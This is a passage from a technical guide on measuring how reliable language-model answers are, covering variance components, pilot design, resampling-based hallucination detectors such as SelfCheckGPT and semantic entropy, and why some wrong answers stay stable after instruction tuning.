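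### Why variance shares do not carry over

A component's share of the variance is that component divided by the total, so it can change because something else in the experiment changed. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages. A program labelled each answer negative, neutral or positive and scored it based on the program's confidence in the label. The language of the question accounted for 26% of the variance in these scores and the brand for 1.5%.

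When Żatuchin left out English, the language share fell to 5%. Leaving out any other language kept it between 26.8% and 28%. English made up an eighth of the answers but received 591 of the 668 negative scores. The models may have been more critical in English, but the program that scored the answers may also have treated English differently. It was trained to recognise sentiment using Twitter posts in eight languages, and English was the only one of them in the study. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the same program scored every answer.

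In the other seven languages, the variance between brands fell by 47%, but the brand share rose from 1.5% to 2.2% because the total variance fell further, by 65%. A rise in share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that brands mattered more, so testers should publish the variance components as well as the shares.

The scoring method can change each source's share of the variance even if the answers stay the same. Messing had three models judge how conservative political answers were, either by rating each from 1 to 5 or by comparing two at a time. Differences between answers within a topic made up 72% of the variance with ratings but only 13% with comparisons, where the judges' overall tendencies and their disagreements about particular answers made up about half. The best next step with ratings is therefore to collect more answers, while with comparisons it is just as important to keep several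 judges. Messing also asked for the judgements differently in the two methods, so the scale alone may not explain the whole change.

The number of conditions needed also depends on the objects being measured. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* cites a 2019 study by Wilson and colleagues of automatically scored essays. To reach a reliability of 0.90 with the same scoring system, students who wrote well needed two essay topics per genre, while struggling writers needed four or five. Similarly, a model may need few wordings for questions about capital cities and many for questions about small libraries. A number based on the average over both kinds would then be too high for the first and too low for the second.

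Variance components can also differ between models. In Messing's simulations, using the components of a model with little random variation to predict the error of a noisier one gave results that were off by more than 50%. Predictions in the other direction were off by at least 127%. The predictions were still right about which design change would be most useful in about nine cases out of ten, so a published study can suggest what to vary in a pilot, but it can't provide the numbers for the D study.

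### Running a pilot

The pilot should resemble the main experiment as closely as possible. The tester draws the pilot's questions at random from the set of interest, uses the same model version and temperature, and scores the answers in the same way. If the aim is to find fabrication, the tester compares the answers by meaning.

The wordings should include some that real users might write. Messing had a language model write the paraphrases and warns that they may be more alike than paraphrases written by different people. If so, the pilot will underestimate the effect of wording. Adding a few wordings from people who haven't seen the others takes little effort and reduces this risk.

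Messing recommends at least 30 questions, three wordings and five runs, which comes to 450 calls. A smaller pilot with two wordings and three runs takes 180 calls and costs under a dollar, but it can only indicate which component is largest. In simulations with three or more wordings, estimates of the wording component were off by less than 4% on average, but large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out in that average. Three wordings provide only two independent comparisons, so the error in a single pilot's estimate can easily be as large as the estimate itself.

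This matters less for telling questions apart, because relative error leaves out the wording component. The interaction is much easier to estimate, since 30 questions and three wordings provide 58 independent comparisons. For average accuracy, more wordings and fewer runs are better. A pilot with 30 questions, eight wordings and two runs takes 480 calls, slightly more than Messing's design, and provides seven independent comparisons between wordings instead of two. It would also reduce the standard error of the interaction estimate from 0.009 to 0.007, given the components of the worked example. Two runs are enough because all 240 prompts contribute to the estimate of run error.

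The tester then puts the components into the formula for the chosen aim and compares the designs that the budget allows. Because the components are only estimates, the tester repeats the comparison with higher and lower values. With 30 questions, the question component of 0.10 would have a standard error of about 0.03. Lowering or raising it by that amount changes the predicted coefficient for five wordings from 0.85 to 0.80 or 0.88. If the preferred design stays the same across this range, the pilot was large enough, but if it changes, adding more pilot questions may be worthwhile.

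Messing checked such a pilot against the full experiment on political answers. The pilot predicted the error variance to within 6% for comparisons. For ratings, its prediction was 25% too low, although it ranked the components correctly. The pilot data were a subset of the full data, so a separate pilot would probably do somewhat worse. It makes sense to use a few more questions or wordings than the D study indicates.

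Predictions are least trustworthy for conditions that the pilot didn't sample. Żatuchin withdrew a D study from an earlier version of the brand paper because it extrapolated beyond the three prompts it was based on and gave no intervals for its predictions. The three prompts were also for different tasks, which were describing a brand, listing its strengths and weaknesses, and saying whether to recommend it. Averaging over more such tasks would not have estimated the effect of rewording any one of them.

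The main experiment should repeat some prompts word for word, even if the D study indicates that one run of each is enough, so that the tester can estimate the run component again and compare it with the pilot estimate. A large difference may mean that the company has updated the model or that the new questions are harder. The tester should then recalculate the components before relying on the predicted precision.

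## Checking a single answer by sampling it again

A D study plans measurements for a whole set of questions, but someone who has read that the library opened on 4 May 1911 has only one question and wants to know whether to believe the answer. They can ask it again in several new conversations and see whether the model gives the same date. Published versions of this check compare the sentences of a longer text, the meanings of short answers, or the details a model gives about a reference.

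### Why invented details should scatter

Invented dates should differ between samples because of the way models learn. In the first stage of training, a model predicts each token of a text and incurs a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose the next token is a stranger's birthday, and nothing the model has learned points to any date. Spreading the probability evenly over 365 days gives a penalty of ln 365, or 5.9. Putting 90% on one arbitrary date and spreading the rest evenly over the others gives a tiny penalty one time in 365 and a large one otherwise, for an average of 8.2. Training therefore favours the even spread, and sampling from it produces a new date nearly every time.

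Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that the first stage of training should leave a model roughly calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. If the model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the training penalty. Later training can undo this calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some answers over others, and less closely afterwards. After such training, a model could therefore give the same invented answer each time it is sampled, without having learned anything new.

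To stop tests from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a guess with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −4. Repeated sampling gives a rough estimate of the model's confidence, which can be compared with the target.

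A model may retain some trace of a fact from training even when its answers are scattered. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who had written 9,108 real academic papers. The error rate, which counts both invented and missing names, was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. The researchers conclude from a follow-up multiple-choice test that most failures on rarely cited papers came from trouble recalling the authors, not from missing knowledge.

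*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same difference. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali. The Hindi and Bengali prompts failed to elicit a fact that the model could produce in other languages.

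### Comparing each sentence with new versions of the text

SelfCheckGPT checks longer texts. The tester sends the same prompt several more times and compares each sentence of the original text with every new text. In the most accurate version, a language model reads one new text at a time and answers whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5. The sentence's suspicion score is the average over the new texts, so 15 "no" and 5 "yes" answers give 0.75.

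In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) tested this on 238 encyclopedia-style passages that GPT-3 wrote, mostly about people. They generated the original passages at temperature 0 and 20 new versions of each at temperature 1. Human annotators labelled 1,908 sentences and found 27% accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely wrong.

The main results are average precisions, meaning the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, averaged as the check flags more and more sentences. Random flagging would give 73%, because 73% of the sentences contained errors. SelfCheckGPT reached 93.4%, compared with 83.2% for a method that used the average token probability in each sentence and 87.5% for one that used the least probable token.

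The check was much weaker when true and false statements appeared together. Manakul and colleagues left out passages that GPT-3 had invented completely and looked for entirely wrong sentences in the rest. Average precision was 53.2%, compared with 29.7% expected by chance. Precision rose to 65.3% when they compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article instead of new samples, so consulting a source is better when one exists.

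Asking whether a new text supports a sentence also penalises true details that the model rarely mentions. Suppose the original text states that a local mill owner paid for the library. If three new texts agree and the other 17 don't discuss the funding, the sentence scores 0.85, even though none of them contradicts it. Another version of SelfCheckGPT avoids much of this problem by comparing only the probabilities of contradiction and support, which a smaller model estimates. It was nearly as accurate, at 92.5%, and took less computation.

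### Grouping short answers by meaning

For a question about one date, the tester can compare the answers directly but has to count different phrasings of the same date as one answer. The Oxford group OATML designed semantic entropy to solve this problem. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) describes a version that needs only the text of the answers.

The tester first samples about ten answers at a temperature above zero. A second model then judges whether one answer entails another, which means that the other must be true if the first is. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. The program takes the answers one at a time and adds each to a matching group, or starts a new group if none matches. Finally, it calculates the entropy,

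H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose that, of ten answers about the library, five give 4 May 1911, three give 12 September 1908 and two give 21 June 1923. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03 nats. If these shares are the true probabilities, the chance that two random answers differ is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. The table gives both measures for this and other splits of ten answers.

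| Number of answers in each group | Entropy (nats) | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

The chance that two answers differ is also the within-question variance for answers that are categories instead of numbers. If each answer scores 1 for the group it belongs to and 0 for the others, the variance for a group with share p is p(1 − p), just as it is for right/wrong scores. For the three groups in the example, these variances add up to 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.62. The average pairwise disagreement over many questions plays the same part as the run error in a G study, except that it also counts a change from one wrong date to another.

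Entropy measures the same spread on a different scale. Disagreement is the average of 1 − p over all the answers, where p is the share of answers that belong to the same group as the given answer. Entropy is the average of −ln p. Both are zero if all the answers agree. But −ln p grows much faster as p approaches zero, so entropy gives more weight to rare answers. A 7–1–1–1 split therefore has higher entropy than a 5–5 split but slightly lower disagreement.

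Small samples distort both measures. The figure of 0.62 includes the chance of drawing the same answer twice and comparing it with itself. Of the 45 pairs of separate answers, 31 differ, so 0.69 is a better estimate of the chance that two new runs will differ. Entropy is harder to correct. Ten answers cannot have an entropy above ln 10, or 2.30, even if the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and the true entropy is 5.9. So testers should compare entropies only between questions with the same number of samples.

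Entropy also describes the question rather than the answer the user received. In a 9–1 split, entropy is 0.33 whether the user received the common date or the rare one. The tester can tell these cases apart by counting how many new answers agree with the original, as SelfCheckGPT does for sentences.

### Asking who wrote a suspect reference

If a user has a book title and wants to know whether the book exists, repeatedly asking the model that yes/no question shows little, because guesses would often agree by chance. Repeatedly asking who wrote the book leaves far more room for guesses to disagree. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) compares this to interviewing witnesses separately and asking them open questions.

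Their procedure asks the model three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the work. The same model then estimates the overlap between each pair of author lists, from 0 to 100%, and the average overlap is the score. A reply that isn't a list of authors counts as no overlap.

Agrawal and colleagues had six models each produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact words found nothing. Four experts checked 100 of these labels and agreed with at least 99. The share of invented titles ranged from 47% for GPT-4 to 77% for Llama 2 13B. In detecting GPT-4's invented titles, the author question had an AUROC of 0.88, about the same as the 0.89 for the best yes/no question, which the model answered ten times. The author question was better for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and combining both kinds of question gave the best results for every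 model. Neither kind worked well on the smallest Llama model.

Related titles can make an invented book look real. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also mistake a real work for an invented one when the model can't recall who wrote it. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that this would be common for little-cited papers, although models may mention such papers less often than famous ones. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a library catalogue is a better check on a reference than either kind of question. Their method is more useful as a pattern for checking details that no catalogue lists.

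### How many samples to take

Agreement in a small sample is weak evidence that the model always gives the same answer. If the model gives an answer 80% of the time, it will give that answer in five out of five samples with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33, and in ten out of ten with probability 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11.

| Probability of the answer | In all of 5 samples | In all of 10 samples | In all of 20 samples |
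|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Five identical answers rule out, at the 95% level, only probabilities below 55% that the model gives that answer. Ten rule out those below 74%, and twenty those below 86%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one different answer, the tester needs 14 samples if the main answer has a probability of 80%, and 29 if it has a probability of 90%. If the main answer's true share is 80%, the observed share has a standard error of 18 percentage points with five samples and 13 with ten.

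Wide scatter takes far fewer samples to detect. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 12 dates, the chance that three answers all agree is 1/144, or 0.7%. This helps explain why three author lists were enough to be useful, and why SelfCheckGPT gained little from a larger sample. Its passage scores correlated with human judgements at 0.76 using four new texts and 0.78 using twenty. A sensible plan is to take three samples first and stop if all three differ. If they agree, it takes more samples to tell an answer with a probability of 80% from one with a probability of 99%.

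The samples can use different wordings. Running five equivalent wordings twice each takes as much compute as running one prompt ten times, and also shows whether the answer depends on the phrasing.

### Choosing a temperature

Manakul et al. and Kossen et al. both sampled at a temperature of 1. Entropy, like agreement between runs, depends on the temperature. Suppose a model's possible answers are three years, each a single token, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at temperature 1. The entropy is 1.03 at that temperature, but it falls to 0.85 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 1.08 at temperature 2.

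High temperatures also make answers that the model has learned well less consistent. If the correct year has a probability of 97% at temperature 1, and three alternatives have 1% each, raising the temperature to 2 lowers the correct year's probability to 77%. Low temperatures hide uncertainty. A temperature of 1 is therefore a reasonable default, but no theory guarantees that it separates right from wrong answers best. A tester who wants another value should compare the two on questions with known answers.

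### Splitting long answers and grouping them correctly

A sentence can contain several claims and be wrong about only one of them. "The library opened on 4 May 1911 in a former bank" contains a date and a location. The tester can split the sentence, turn each claim into a question, and sample answers to each question separately. Each question must name the library and the town, because a new conversation doesn't include the rest of the text. The question should also leave out the claimed answer, since "Did it open on 4 May 1911?" can bias the model toward answering yes.

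Splitting an answer into claims and sampling each one takes more computation. Checking 20 claims with ten samples each requires 200 answers, which the program then has to group. SelfCheckGPT would need only 20 new texts to check 20 sentences, although it would then have to compare each sentence with each text, making 400 comparisons.

Grouping can make consistent answers look unstable. "4 May 1911" entails "1911" but not the reverse, so a program that requires entailment in both directions puts them in different groups. If eight answers gave the full date and two gave only the year, the entropy would be 0.50 instead of 0. Asking for a full date in a fixed format prevents many of these errors. Long answers are harder to group because one may add a detail that another omits.

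Grouping can also hide real disagreement. Datta and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group answers whose lists have a cosine similarity above 0.75. This kind of method works across languages, but it may group "4 May 1911" with "14 May 1911" because the phrases are so similar. Agrawal and colleagues found that text matching was inaccurate for lists of authors' names, so they had a language model compare the lists. With any method, the tester can read a few dozen groups to see which kind of error is more common.

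### What the newest comparison found

In early tests, semantic entropy detected errors consistently better than measures based on token probabilities, for both short answers and longer texts, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods under the same conditions in *OpenHalDet*, and their results were less favourable to semantic entropy.

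Li and colleagues used 17 datasets and four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the sampling methods, each model produced five extra answers at a temperature of 1. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label the original answers right or wrong against reference answers, and left out replies in which a model declined to answer. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the four models. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, while TruthfulQA covers subjects on which people often hold false beliefs.

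| Method | Extra answers | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average of all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 5 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.62–0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.58–0.62 |
| Perplexity | None | 0.76–0.91 | 0.56–0.69 | 0.65–0.73 |
| Asking the model if its answer is correct | 1 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.67–0.72 |
| SAPLMA, a trained probe | None | 0.83–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.73–0.78 |

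Perplexity is calculated from the average token probability in the original answer, and is higher when the tokens were less probable. SAPLMA is a small classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal calculations.

The sampling methods did best on TriviaQA, which most resembles the library question. They did worse on TruthfulQA, where a model may repeat the same popular falsehood every time. The overall averages include tasks such as summarising and programming, where good answers can differ, so they are a poor guide to how well the methods check dates and names. On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT was about as good as the trained probe, but perplexity, which needs no resampling, did nearly as well for two of the four models.

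The results probably understate what semantic entropy can do. Li and colleagues used a different entailment model from earlier work and weighted each sampled answer by its probability. Sampling already favours probable answers, so this weighting counts probability twice, which simple counting avoids. Suppose three of five sampled answers are 1911, which the model assigns a probability of 50%, and two are 1908, which it assigns 20%. Weighting changes their shares from 60% and 40% to 79% and 21%, and lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.51.

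The comparison also makes weak methods look better than they are, because Li and colleagues used the test data to decide whether a high or low score from each method meant "suspect". A method that ranked the answers backwards on one dataset would therefore still have an AUROC above 0.5 there.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to the strongest current models, which are far larger. In a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.72 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.70 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.79 for perplexity. Larger models may make fewer errors that vary from sample to sample, but one model is not enough to establish a trend.

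In tests with four models and five languages, Datta and colleagues also found that methods using the model's internal calculations outperformed sampling. In languages with less training text, such as Bengali, the models answered far fewer questions correctly, but the checks' accuracy often fell much less, so a check can still be useful where the model itself performs poorly.

### Cost and cheaper substitutes

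Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. Most of that computation goes into generating the extra answers. In timing tests by Li and colleagues, semantic entropy took 444 seconds for up to 100 answers. A method that used the same samples but only compared their words took 435 seconds, so grouping by meaning added very little time. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds. Generating ten short answers to check one doubtful date costs almost nothing, but a company that checks every reply to every user would pay several times as much for each reply.

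One substitute requires a single extra answer. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, asked GPT-3 a question, then asked it again with the start of the answer filled in as "I am not sure but it could be". On 1,000 questions that require combining facts, the two answers agreed for 88% of the questions GPT-3 first got right and 45% of those it first got wrong. A check that flags every disagreement would therefore pass 88% of the right answers and flag 55% of the wrong ones. Its AUROC is the average of those two rates, or about 0.71.

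The method may work even if the added phrase doesn't express doubt. When the answer began with "It must be", agreement was 83% for right answers and 33% for wrong ones, which gives a slightly better AUROC of 0.75. Any change to the prompt might alter an answer the model gives with low confidence. Human annotators judged whether the answers agreed, so an automatic version could be less accurate.

Probes estimate uncertainty without sampling extra answers. As a model processes each token, it calculates long lists of numbers called hidden states. Kossen and colleagues recorded the hidden state for each of many training questions, sampled ten answers to each at a temperature of 1, and calculated the semantic entropy. They labelled each entropy as high or low and trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state. Training needs no answer key, because the labels come from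 disagreement among the model's own answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, and it can even make an estimate before the model writes its first token.

The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. To test whether they responded to uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to the questions it was asked. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell as well. Some of the highest AUROCs may have come from probes recognising the type of question. One medical dataset, for example, contained many yes/no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy.

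These entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correct and incorrect answers when the test questions resembled the training questions. On new kinds of question, the entropy probes had AUROCs 8 to 11 points higher (on a scale of 100) for three smaller models. They still did worse than sampling ten answers.

A probe that predicts instability will also miss wrong answers that never vary. Probes trained on correctness can learn to catch some of these, which may be why SAPLMA did so much better than the sampling methods on TruthfulQA. But SAPLMA's training data included other questions from the same dataset, an advantage it wouldn't have with an unfamiliar subject. Datta and colleagues found that probes trained only in English did poorly in other languages. Both kinds of probe require access to hidden states, which commercial chatbots generally don't provide, so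 chatbot users have to rely on asking the question again.

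## Wrong answers that stay the same

Repeating a question can expose an error only if the model's answer varies. If a model dates a bridge to 1887 in ten runs out of ten, the entropy of its answers is zero whether or not the date is right. More runs don't help, because in reliability theory a constant error is part of the true score. Agreement across runs is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right when more of the model's errors are stable.

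*Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives the figures needed to work this out for FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. After small open models answered the questions, the researchers sampled eight more answers at temperature 0.7 and checked whether they were unanimous. The last two rows of the table follow from the others.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 69.9% | 60.1% |
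| Unanimous answers | 82% | 36% |
| Answers both unanimous and wrong | 19% | 5% |
| Share of wrong answers that are unanimous | 63% | 13% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 23% | 14% |

A check that flags every answer without full agreement would catch only 37% of Qwen's errors but pass 90% of its right answers, for an AUROC of 0.64. It would catch 87% of Llama's errors but pass only 52% of its right answers, for an AUROC of 0.70. The check works slightly better on Llama, the less accurate model, because Llama's errors vary more. Many FinQA errors probably come from misreading or miscalculation, so the proportions may differ for dates and names.

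Consistency is also a poor reason to prefer one model to another. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, in medical tasks, more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes than others with similar benchmark scores. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict vulnerability to mistakes on that concept.

How well a method detects errors depends heavily on which errors a researcher includes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues that took 15 samples per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied across samples and 0.46 for errors that never did. The second figure is below 0.5 because a stable error has almost no entropy, while some right answers vary a little and so look more suspect.

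### The same accuracy with different kinds of error

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested how stable errors are when the prompt changes. They gave multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks to 16 open models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the answer options in 20 ways. On TruthfulQA, they arranged the six example questions that precede each question in 50 different orders. On Wiki-FACTOR, which asks for the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, they used a program to write ten paraphrases. They counted the option with the highest average token probability as the model's answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

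Accuracy barely changed between orders. Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across the 20 orders. Yet it changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions, and ten of the 16 models changed their answers on more than half of them. In the terms of generalizability theory, the wording component was tiny and the question×wording interaction was large, so with a new order a model lost about as many right answers as it gained.

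Even one odd answer in 20 counts as a change, so Ganesh and colleagues also calculated the chance that two randomly chosen prompts give the same answer. They called a question stable if this chance was at least 80%. With 20 prompts, a question can have two odd answers and remain stable, but not three.

By this standard, most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, while many more of the errors on Med-HALT varied, although accuracy on both was typically between 25% and 30%. The models gave stable correct answers to only 15–20% of the questions. The method may explain some of the difference between the benchmarks, because shuffling the options exposes a model's preference for a certain position, whereas reordering the examples leaves the question unchanged. The questions also differ, since those in TruthfulQA target common misconceptions.

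Ganesh and colleagues then examined four scores that researchers use to detect errors. For each model, they compared the average score of right answers with that of wrong answers, and the average score of stable answers with that of varying answers. Across three benchmarks, the difference between stable and varying answers was statistically significant in 11 of 12 tests. The difference between right and wrong answers was significant in six, none of them on TruthfulQA.

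They conclude that such methods detect consistency, not correctness. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes too far, because three of the four scores distinguished right from wrong answers on each of the other two benchmarks. Significance tests on averages also don't show how well a score sorts individual answers. None of the four scores involved sampling new answers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about repeated questioning.

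The models are also old, and the newest, Llama 3 8B, dates from 2024. Multiple-choice questions limit how much wrong answers can vary, because a model that might otherwise invent a new date in each run has only a few to choose from. Nobody checked that the automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning. The results are therefore better evidence that answers can change while accuracy stays steady than of how often current chatbots repeat a mistake.

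### Misconceptions and outdated facts

A language model can repeat a popular falsehood as consistently as a well-known fact. When Ganesh and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct who first refused to give up a bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, it consistently named Rosa Parks, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. A plausible explanation is that far more texts tell Parks's story, so a model will tend to give her name in every run. Ganesh and colleagues based this explanation on web searches and did not trace the error to the model's training text.

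This is why semantic entropy does badly on TruthfulQA. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.60 for four models, including 0.58 for Qwen2-7B. The test used right and wrong answers to the same questions, which puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage because it is measured for a question, not for a particular answer. But Li and colleagues tested answers that the models had written themselves and found almost the same range, 0.54 to 0.60, so the design of the test can't be the main reason for the low scores.

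Outdated sources have a similar effect. If a town elected a new mayor after a model's training ended, all the texts the model learned from name the old one, and all its answers will too. The model learned both this wrong answer and the one about Rosa Parks from its sources, so neither is a fabrication.

### How later training can make a guess stable

A fabricated answer can become stable when training sharpens the model's probabilities. After the first stage of training, developers usually tune a model to follow instructions by training it on sample answers and then, in many cases, on pairs of answers in which one is better. A common method for the second step, direct preference optimization, rewards the model for widening the gap between the probabilities of the better and the worse answer, however wide the gap already is.

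Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 20% to one wrong opening date for the library and 2% to each of forty other dates. Two runs agree less than 6% of the time. Later training that triples every gap between the logarithms of these probabilities has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to one third. The leading date's probability rises to 96%, and two runs agree 92% of the time, although that date is still wrong.

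Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured this sharpening in five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They asked 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the tuned models as in the base models. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 493.

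| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share of tuned model's errors that are confident | Share of tuned model's confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 11% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 13% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 5% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 16% | 23% |

Confident errors are still a minority of all errors. Of the tuned Mistral-7B's 12,971 wrong answers, 11,605 fell below the 95% threshold. But confident answers were wrong much more often after tuning, 11–26% of the time compared with 3–4% in the base models.

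Some of the increase comes from the prompts, since the tuned models received the questions in a chat format and the base models did not. When the prompt was just the question, three tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. The exact multiples are doubtful because the paper gives different counts for the same model, such as 1,768 confident errors for the tuned Qwen3-8B in one comparison and 924 in another. But confident errors increased in every comparison of a base model with its finished tuned version.

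In one model family with public versions from each training stage, confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on sample answers, 621 after preference training and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Confident correct answers also rose, from 6% to 25% of all questions. In a family based on Mistral-7B, however, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after training on sample answers, then rose to 655 after preference training. Huang and colleagues attribute the dip to longer answers, whose extra words lower the average probability.

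Huang and colleagues also sampled ten new answers for 1,000 of the confident errors, at several temperatures. They report that 68.4% of Mistral-7B's errors and 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's persisted at a temperature of 0.7. They describe these percentages in one place as shares of the errors and in another as shares of the new samples, so the Mistral figure may not mean that 68.4% of the errors recurred in all ten samples. If it is a share of errors, about 930 of Mistral's 12,971 wrong answers, or 7%, were both confident and stable. Some of the less confident errors are probably stable too, but Huang and colleagues did not resample them.

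Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the persistence to 44% for Mistral and 50% for Qwen. This did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, because confident correct answers also varied more. For Mistral, the AUROC of agreement among confident answers rose only from 0.535 to 0.548.

Huang and colleagues found that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones, but they don't specify which answers these figures cover. The 0.51 is close to what they found for agreement among confident answers alone, and selecting confident answers removes most of the variation that such a check depends on. Resampling can still be useful for tuned models. Li and colleagues, who did not select answers by confidence, measured AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.79 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA.

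### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may also repeat a wrong answer even though it has learned the right one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the same questions with different introductory text, such as an instruction to be accurate or a description of a hesitant user. Between 3% and 14% of the answers became wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and accurate.

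Of the errors on questions the model could answer, 9–43% had high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. One of the three measures was semantic entropy, so the result applies to resampling as well as to token probabilities. Even the highest figures combined imply that confident errors affected about 6% of such questions.

The model had the information needed to answer correctly, so these errors are not fabrications. The prompt that led to "Arctic fox" made the right answer harder to produce. Someone who repeated only that prompt could easily see the same answer every time and wrongly conclude that the model had learned a falsehood.

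### Stable errors in newer models

More capable models make fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors may be the same each time the question is asked. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested leading models on the US law school admission test. The models gave the same answer all five times to 89–95% of 1,037 practice questions. When they were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option all five times. Taking GPT-5's most common answer instead of its first one corrected only 18 answers.

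Reasoning before answering seems to make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models, each with its reasoning mode on and off. Both answered five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge problems, with eight samples per problem. For both models and on all five sets, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. With the 8-billion-parameter model on one mathematics set, that chance rose from 38% to 51%.

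Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. Users of a reasoning model are therefore less likely to receive a wrong answer, but when they do, repeating the question is less likely to expose it.

On hard questions, a model can answer consistently and still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed samples collected by 53 participants in a university course, who asked each question 50 times. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for 77% of the results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate overall but less consistent. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller check of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 found similar overconfidence.

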